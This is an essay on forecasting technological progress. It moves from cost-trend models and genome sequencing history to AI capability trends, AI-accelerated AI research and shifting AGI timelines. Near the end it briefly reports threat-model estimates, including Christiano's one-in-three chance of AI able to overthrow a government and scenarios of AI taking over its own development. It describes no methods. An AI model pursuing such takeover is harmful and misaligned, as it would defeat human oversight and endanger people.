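Farmer and Lafond assumed that the logarithm of each year's cost equals the previous year's plus a fixed drift and a random shock:

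y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, which is negative when the cost is falling, and the shocks n(t) follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10 percent in a typical year. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

The more familiar method is to fit a straight line through all the points and treat any departure from it as temporary. If solar panels were unusually expensive one year, that method would expect the price to go back to the line. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest figure:

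forecast for τ years ahead = y(t) + τ × average yearly change so far

The average change depends only on the first and last figures, because everything in between cancels out.

For a forecaster with m yearly changes to work from, the average squared error, in units of σ², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks that accumulate over the horizon, and past data can't remove it. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift. That error repeats every year, so its contribution grows with the square of the horizon, but more data shrinks it. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster having to estimate σ as well. The table gives the square root of the whole expression, which is the typical error as a multiple of σ.

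| Years ahead | With 5 yearly changes | With 10 yearly changes | With 30 yearly changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 6.0 |

For solar panels, σ is about 0.15, so a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes is typically off by a factor of 3.2. With thirty yearly changes, the typical error falls to a factor of 1.8.

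### What the hindcasts found

Most of the tests used only five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that carry over from one year to the next. Adding one parameter for the carry-over, with the same value for every technology, was enough to match the errors. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slower than the trend implied, although they had little data at that range.

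The errors also shrank as the forecasts used more years of data, up to 16 yearly changes. If drifts changed often, old data would mislead and a short record would give better forecasts. Some of the 53 technologies did have clear trend breaks. The model doesn't predict these breaks, but the results include the errors they caused, and Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting hopeless.

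The evidence is good for ordinary technologies but weak for takeoffs. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, plastics and metals, most of which fell in cost by 2 to 12 percent a year. Technologies with longer records also supply far more forecasts. American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of all forecasts. DNA sequencing, which had the fastest fall in cost and the largest shocks in the collection, has 13 years of data and accounts for only 28 forecasts. Giving every technology equal weight made little difference to the results.

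Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Dropping them suited a study of technologies that improve, but a forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out.

Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, forecasts hardly any better than a time trend. In tests by Lafond and colleagues, the two usually erred in the same direction. Wright's law has an advantage only if the growth of cumulative production has varied a lot, because only then can a forecaster see how cost responds to production. A single good or bad year adds little variation, since it barely changes the cumulative total. Lafond and colleagues did not test sequencing because they had no production figures for it.

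A forecaster who wants a date from Wright's law also has to forecast production, which may be harder than forecasting cost. Farmer and Lafond calculated in an aside that solar would supply a fifth of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if its growth continued, though they had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. In 2025 solar still supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy consumption.

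### From cost errors to date errors

An error in cost becomes an error in time through the halving time. If the cost turns out F times higher than the forecast, it has log₂ F more halvings to go, so the date moves by

h × log₂ F

where h is the halving time. A tenfold error is 3.3 halvings. At a halving time of 1.63 years, the average for sequencing up to October 2007, that is 5.4 years. At 4.9 months, the average for the next four years, it is 16 months, and at the 6.9 years typical of solar panels it is 23 years.

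Faster improvement makes a technology easier to date, but it also comes with noisier costs, and the two effects nearly cancel. Farmer and Lafond found that σ rises almost in proportion to the speed of improvement, roughly as 0.02 plus 0.76 times the absolute value of the drift. With ten yearly changes and their allowance for shocks that carry over, a forecast that a price will be reached in ten years is typically off by about six years for a technology with a drift of −0.10, and by about five years for one with a drift of −0.50.

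Their forecast for solar panels was too high by a factor of about 3.6. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and at the earlier rate of decline they would have cost about 27 cents in 2024. By then, Chinese manufacturers were selling them for around 10 cents, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars. The trend line would not have reached that price until about 2037, 13 years late. The actual price was still within the 95 percent range, which by their formula went down to about 6 cents. Wright's law would have missed by slightly more, even with the correct production figures, because cumulative production had grown more slowly than before.

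### Sequencing costs, forecast from 2007 and from 2011

In October 2007, sequencing a human genome cost $7.15 million. If the cost had kept falling at its average rate since 2001, it would have been about $1.3 million in October 2011. The actual cost was $7,743, lower by a factor of 168. At the earlier rate, it would not have fallen that far until 2023, twelve years later.

A forecaster who then switched to the new rate would have made the opposite mistake. Extending the rate of the previous four years from October 2011 gives a one-dollar genome by early 2017, but in February 2017 a genome cost $1,015. The table adds a third forecast, which uses the whole record up to October 2011. The costs come from *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

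| Forecast made in | Data used | Halving time | Cost in February 2017 | First genome under $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2007 | 2001–2007 | 1.63 years | $134,000 | 2028 |
| October 2011 | 2007–2011 | 4.9 months | 86 cents | late 2012 |
| October 2011 | 2001–2011 | 8.9 months | $53 | late 2013 |
| (What happened) | | | $1,015 | February 2019 |

The longer record gives the better forecast from 2011, as Farmer and Lafond would expect, but that forecast is still wrong by a factor of 19. Using only the most recent data would not have made either forecast accurate. Costs had been falling more slowly than average in the years just before October 2007, so a forecast based on those years would have missed by more. By 2011 the fall had slowed to one halving every eight months, but even that rate puts the $1,000 genome too early, in 2013.

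Converting the one-dollar forecast's error to years is misleading. At a halving time of 4.9 months, a thousandfold error equals only about four years. But the halving time had changed, and a genome still cost $525 in May 2022. At the average pace from late 2015 to that month, the price would fall to one dollar around 2070.

Error bars computed with Farmer and Lafond's method differ enormously between the two dates. From October 2007, the 95 percent range for 2011 runs from roughly $280,000 to $6 million. Yearly progress with Sanger sequencing had been fairly regular, so the range is narrow, and the actual cost was far outside it. From October 2011, with four wildly uneven years to go on, the range for October 2016 runs from a tiny fraction of a cent to more than $400,000. The actual cost was inside that range, but nobody could have planned anything with it. (Both ranges are approximate, since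 the method is least reliable with so few data points.)

The model cannot date a trend break in advance, and past breaks only widen its error bars. It is much easier to recognise a break that has already begun. The cost of a genome fell by 57 percent in the quarter to January 2008 and by 56 percent in the next, while the largest earlier quarterly fall was 29 percent. Anyone with these figures could have seen in April 2008 that something had changed, and the cost then fell a further 175-fold.

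Smaller changes are harder to interpret. In early 2004 the cost halved in six months, which might have looked like the start of a takeoff, but then it went back to falling slowly. The end of the fast phase was also hard to identify. Costs barely moved for six months in 2010 before falling again, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected the pause that began in late 2011 to be temporary too.

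### Why early data hide the ceiling

Fitting an S-curve might seem a better way to foresee the end of a fast phase, but the equation of the logistic curve shows why early data cannot do this:

x(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

where K is the ceiling and r the initial growth rate. At time t0, the inflection point, x is at half its ceiling and growing by its largest amount per year. Long before that, the exponential term is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is very nearly

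x(t) ≈ K exp(r(t − t0)) = K exp(−r t0) × exp(rt)

A forecaster can estimate r and the product K exp(−r t0) from early data, but not K or t0 separately. Making the ceiling K ten times higher and the inflection point t0 later by ln 10 / r years gives the same product and almost exactly the same early curve. The table shows two such curves, which both start by doubling every year.

| Year | Ceiling 100, inflection in year 10 | Ceiling 1,000, inflection in year 13.3 |
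| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.390 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 |
| 12 | 80 | 286 |
| 15 | 97 | 762 |

In year 4 the curves differ by 1.4 percent, less than the error in most real measurements. By year 8 the difference is 22 percent, but the lower curve is then only two years from its inflection point.

Noise makes the problem worse. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology with a drift of −0.50 has a σ of about 0.40. Estimating its rate of improvement from five yearly changes therefore leaves a standard error of about 0.18 (0.40 divided by the square root of 5), or 36 percent of the rate. If a logistic curve were equally noisy, its slowdown would match this error only once the technology had reached 36 percent of its ceiling.

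Knowing the ceiling from some other source solves most of the problem, because then

t0 = t + ln(K/x − 1) / r

Suppose x is 1.54 in year 4 and doubling every year. If the forecaster knows the ceiling is 100, the formula gives an inflection point six years later, in year 10. Forecasters of sequencing costs had no comparable figure to put into the formula.

Even a logistic curve that fit the past data perfectly would not date a takeoff like the one in 2008, because its percentage growth always falls. The switch to new sequencing machines in effect started a new curve.

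### Experts who said it was far off

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks that even the people building a technology usually can't date a breakthrough, although they know things that cost data don't show. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he claims that five years before a major invention appears, even leading scientists very often still think it is decades away. He thinks confident forecasts are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

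His first example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew in December 1903. The source is a speech Wright gave in Paris in November 1908, which Great Aviation Quotes reproduces. He was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, and a modest story suits a medal acceptance speech, but there is no particular reason to doubt him.

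The remark does not seem to have been his settled view. In a letter of May 1900, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". He made the remark in 1901, after a disappointing season with a glider that produced far less lift than the brothers had calculated. They then built a wind tunnel, and by the autumn of 1902 a new glider was carrying them more than 600 feet. By then he would probably have given a much shorter estimate.

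Yudkowsky's second example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first such reaction. But someone who is 90 percent confident should be wrong one time in ten, so a single case doesn't show that Fermi judged badly. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said in 1940 that net power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years off, but he says he has lost the citation. Other physicists were more hopeful, including Leo Szilard, who worked with Fermi and had applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934.

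Yudkowsky also cites Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". The first chain reaction was nine years away and the first commercial nuclear power plant more than twenty, so neither was imminent. Rutherford was also right about the method he knew, which was to fire particles at atoms and split them one at a time. Physicists did not discover fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford's experience gave him little basis for predicting it, just as the price of Sanger sequencing gave little basis for predicting the machines that replaced it.

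One objection to examples like these is that people remember failed pessimistic predictions and forget failed optimistic ones. The first four predictions in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* were all too pessimistic. Lord Kelvin called heavier-than-air flying machines impossible in 1895, and a 1903 New York Times editorial estimated that a working one would take one to ten million years. Wright's estimate of fifty years is third on the list.

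Optimists of the same period failed just as badly. Hiram Maxim, inventor of a machine gun, built a steam-powered flying machine weighing over four tons. According to American Ideal's *The Secret of Flight*, it collapsed in 1894 after flying a few feet, and he declared theoretical success and gave up. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, spent $50,000 of War Department money on an aircraft that crashed twice in the last three months of 1903. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay saw the same pattern in AI, complaining in MetaFilter's discussion, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), that AI had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

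Forecasts recorded before the outcome are a fairer test, and they err in both directions. The chess experts surveyed in 1989 predicted the champion's defeat by a computer eight years too late, while the builders of Deep Thought predicted it five years too early. Official projections of solar power were too low for well over a decade. Farmer and Lafond cite work showing that for several decades experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

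Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection. He grants that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. But he argues that people usually say "fifty years" because they can't see how to do the thing, and that this feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He therefore needs to show only that pessimistic forecasts carry little information, not that they are usually wrong. Even that would require comparing how often experts say "fifty years" when a breakthrough is near with how often they say it when one is far off. A handful of famous cases can't provide that comparison, since all of them were chosen because the breakthrough came.

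A forecast like Wright's could also have been reasonable but unlucky. One reader of the essay compared it to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the last. If a breakthrough has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the expected wait is always fifty years, and someone who says so every year is right every time. The chance that it comes within two years is about 4 percent, so about one in 25 such forecasts would look as foolish as Wright's through luck alone. People would be more likely to remember and quote that forecast than the other 24.

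The die is a poor model when progress can be measured along the way, as it was with chess ratings. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Grace (2021) expects evidence about AI to keep accumulating, and reads him as expecting uncertainty to stay much the same until the end. She does not test her view against history, but the Wrights' glider flights of 1902 fit it. Fermi's change of mind also fits, since Yudkowsky agrees that Fermi had given up his earlier doubts by three months before the first chain reaction.

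Yudkowsky answers that only people inside the leading project could see those signs. That was largely true of flight, because the Wrights worked alone and published little, and of nuclear energy, because of wartime secrecy. It was much less true of chess computers, which played in public tournaments, or of sequencing machines, which their makers advertised to every large laboratory before costs fell.

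## What the historical cases say about AI capabilities

AI developers and outside testers publish new results almost every month, so forecasters can see much more of AI's progress than anyone could see of the Wrights' or Fermi's. Some of these results look like steady exponential growth, and others look like a change of method or a threshold effect.

### Time horizons

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, produces the series that comes closest to a steady exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that it will succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. METR tries the models on over a hundred software tasks and fits a curve of the form

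chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a changed set of tasks, and the doubling time it finds depends heavily on the starting year. The last column extends each trend from a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026.

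| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | autumn 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | end of 2027 |

The growth rate must have risen, because a steady exponential would give about the same doubling time from any starting year. The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, argues that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Once this training uses a large share of the total computing power, it can grow only as fast as that total.

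METR's series can't show whether that has happened, because METR needs tasks that a model fails to estimate its horizon, and the best models now fail too few. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's confidence interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. By April 2026 the best model had reached about 17 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable. The human times are also uncertain, since METR has measured them for only five of its 31 long tasks.

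The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI forecasts, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95 or 99 percent. The model of a task with many steps gives a rough estimate of those horizons. If the chance of failure is the same in every minute of work, an AI that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks will succeed 95 percent of the time on 71-minute tasks and 99 percent of the time on 14-minute tasks. In that model all the horizons double together, so a stricter bar delays the date when AI can do tasks of a given length but doesn't change how fast the horizon grows. METR's results fit this, since its horizons at 80 percent reliability are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate.

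A harder problem is that the tasks differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself acknowledges: a computer can score every task automatically, no other agents are involved, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR examined areas beyond software, using less reliable data. Horizons grew at broadly similar rates in most areas, but they were far shorter when a model had to operate a computer through its screen, and self-driving cars improved more slowly.

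### The trend break of 2024

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines the results of more than fifty tests into its Capabilities Index. The index works like a chess rating, with tests instead of opponents. Each model gets a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and the expected score on a test rises with C − D along an S-shaped curve. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

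Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, though it describes the data from before 2023 as very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90 percent and finds a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent, in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

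Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It resembles the arrival of next-generation sequencing. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted the three measures best. The reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

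The dates fit less well. OpenAI released its first preview of o1 in September 2024, five months after the April break that Epoch AI found in its index. But the April date is only approximate, because Epoch looked for a single break and notes that a real acceleration could be more gradual.

The best score had reached 174 by November 2026, according to Globaia, a website that compiles AI data. That is 24 points above GPT-5, a rise of about 19 points a year since August 2025. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that two models shared the lead, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch had put the best score at 167 in September, so it rose 7 points in two months, a gain that would normally take six. This is far from a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, which requires a jump worth ten years of progress. Such a jump would be 150 points, and the entire rise since GPT-4 is 52.

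The trend break also depends on the scale. A cost in dollars has a natural unit, and halving it means the same thing in 2001 as in 2011. *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily as large as the step from 85 to 100. Someone could stretch the lower part of Epoch's scale until the growth before 2024 looked as fast as the growth afterwards. The break is more believable because METR's horizons, which are measured in hours, also sped up, though by less than half as much.

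### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports a score of 62.7 percent in September.

This looks like a threshold effect, and an intermediate result supports that reading. ARC Prize gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2 percent in July. Dividing a score by the percentage still missing converts it to odds, so 62.7 percent becomes 62.7/37.3, or 1.7. The odds rose from 0.005 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September, doubling about every three weeks in both periods. The best score therefore improved at an even pace on this scale, while the percentage rose sharply because it was passing through the steep middle of an S-curve. However, three results from different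 models are weak evidence, and a forecaster in March had only one of them. Developers may also have worked on this kind of puzzle after the test was released.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent on the same day with a different one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model, which controls the tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The other harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions, and it also cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to $19,000. The standard score is the right one for comparisons over time, but the gap suggests that good memory software is a complement that can raise a model's results without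 changing the model.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long disagreed with Yudkowsky about what such cases imply. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an AI with enormous effects, someone will have built a slightly worse one with slightly smaller effects. He expected world output to complete a doubling over four years before its first doubling in a single year.

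When the two debated the question in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that smooth economic curves are little help in predicting when a new ability will arrive. He pointed to human evolution, since humans went to the Moon with brains similar to those of other apes. He also cited inventions such as the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor, which were almost useless until they worked.

AI Impacts' results partly support each view. Large, robust jumps were rare, about one per thousand years of trend, as Christiano would expect. But most of the largest came from new methods that could not be foreseen from the old trend.

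Christiano and Yudkowsky also agreed on a test, which was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2022 Christiano put the chance at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is mild evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he had thought the result at least twice as likely as Christiano had, though both had thought it improbable.

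Even the gradual takeoff that Christiano described was fast. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent for the world economy now. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a series of lectures, he expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano doesn't derive his risk estimates from history. He says that an AI takeover has no reference class and that any probability is a subjective opinion.

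### Electrification and slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products that use them and the spread of those products through the economy. They point to electric motors, which took decades to raise productivity because owners had to rebuild their factories, and they likewise expect AI to spread at the pace that people and organisations can change. They add that safety rules slow adoption most where mistakes do the most harm.

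Their argument is about AI's effects on the economy, so rapid progress on tests doesn't refute it. The writer Sebastian Mallaby makes the same distinction in an interview in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. He thinks the technology is advancing extremely fast but companies will take a while to reorganise around it, except in areas such as programming. Globaia, summarising Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, says the share of firms using AI agents is still below 10 percent in most business functions.

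Revenue has grown much faster than one might expect from those adoption figures. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This apparent takeoff could happen without either large company speeding up, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total over time. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If Anthropic has 10 percent of their combined revenue, the two together grow about 4.2-fold. If it has half, they grow 6.8-fold, and the combined rate keeps climbing towards tenfold as Anthropic's share rises.

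Electrification may be a poor guide to how long AI will take to spread, because factory owners had to put up new buildings, while an office can start using a new model the day it comes out. But Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people bought electric motors for decades before learning to arrange factories around them, and that AI revenue likewise measures purchases rather than results.

### No three billion bases

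Nobody knows what test score would amount to human-level ability, so AI has no counterpart to the genome's three billion bases.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, ran into this problem when it used METR's time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

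As long as growth stays exponential, an unclear target has a limited effect on the forecast date. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, forecasters who require horizons of 200 and 2,000 hours will give dates only 14 months apart, and even a thousandfold disagreement about the required horizon shifts the date by 3.6 years. The dates can differ by more if the target also requires abilities that the tests don't measure, since a longer horizon on tidy software tasks won't necessarily mean progress on those abilities.

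### AI that speeds up AI research

AI also differs from sequencing because a model can write code and run experiments for the people who train its successor, a kind of help that sequencing machines could not give their makers. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of technology provides the tools to build the next, applies more literally to AI research than to the genome project.

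But research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose the first doubling of a capability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before.

| Time needed for | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 doublings | 22 months | 24 months | 27 months |
| 5 doublings | 40 months | 60 months | 98 months |
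| 10 doublings | 54 months | 120 months | 399 months |

If k is below 1, the acceleration sustains itself. At 0.8, any number of doublings would fit into five years, so something else would have to stop the process. Early data do little to distinguish the three cases, which are only five months apart after two doublings, just as early data do little to reveal the ceiling of an S-curve.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI was not yet speeding up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. On 5 November, METR published a study of Anthropic by Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it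 had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The main evidence in the public version of the study comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers, because models could not yet make the most important contributions on their own.

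In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but it is compatible with the smaller figure. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes half as long. Cheaper sequencing did so little for drug discovery for the same reason.

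There are several reasons to doubt the doubling:

- Adding other companies' models reduces the acceleration to 1.4 times. METR thinks this figure could be more accurate if Anthropic had been behind its rivals in 2025, or too low if rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests.
- Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.
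- The index favours tasks that are easy to check, where AI probably improves fastest.

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors might well like a company that improves twice as fast. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though they let it use their models for free.

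The acceleration is clear only in models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Yudkowsky's claim that only insiders can see a breakthrough coming therefore fits AI in 2026 better than it fit chess.

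Even insiders can't yet say whether the acceleration will lead to further acceleration. Globaia reports an argument from the newsletter Scheme that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. If today's pace holds, 2027 will see roughly two years of progress at the old rate, compared with four to five in the AI Futures Project's model of a feedback loop. METR saw no clear bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

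The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that the tests reflect real research at all. In September he interpreted OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks as showing no growth. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which he published in November, compares newer figures from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's chart. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied, and that the gap is widening.

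Naam and METR could both be right. METR measured well-specified tasks at Anthropic, while Naam looked at messy work, with almost all his data from other companies. If messy work is what limits AI research, his figures matter more for estimating feedback. But they cover only a few months, and the mix of tasks staff give a model changes as the model improves.

### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions, and forecasters have changed them by years at a time. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it beats most professionals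 in every mainly non-physical occupation. But in another 2026 report, the institute said recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. The question requires one system to pass several specific tests, including a strict conversation test and one based on an old video game. A company can make enormous progress without anyone running that exact combination, so the date partly depends on whether someone does. The later date therefore doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters saw AI slowing down.

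The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts more sharply. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, based its scenario on 2027 being the most likely year for AI to take over its own development. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reports that by the end of 2025 the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his prediction to around 2030. In August 2026 the group's forecasts had hardly changed. After METR published its study, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

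They took METR's central estimate to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a pace that high by November at less than 4 percent. Zvi says that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast for the year.

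The group was right to move its dates, because the result was unlikely under its old model, but it is much less clear how far to move them. In October 2011, someone who extended the previous four years of sequencing costs would have expected the $1,000 genome in 2012, but it arrived in 2019. The simplest of the group's new forecasts also extends a recent, faster rate, measured over about a year. Progress that used to take two years takes 16 months at the low end of METR's confidence interval and less than nine months at the high end.

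In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat below 50 percent, and advises against any plan that fails if AI arrives that early or takes longer.
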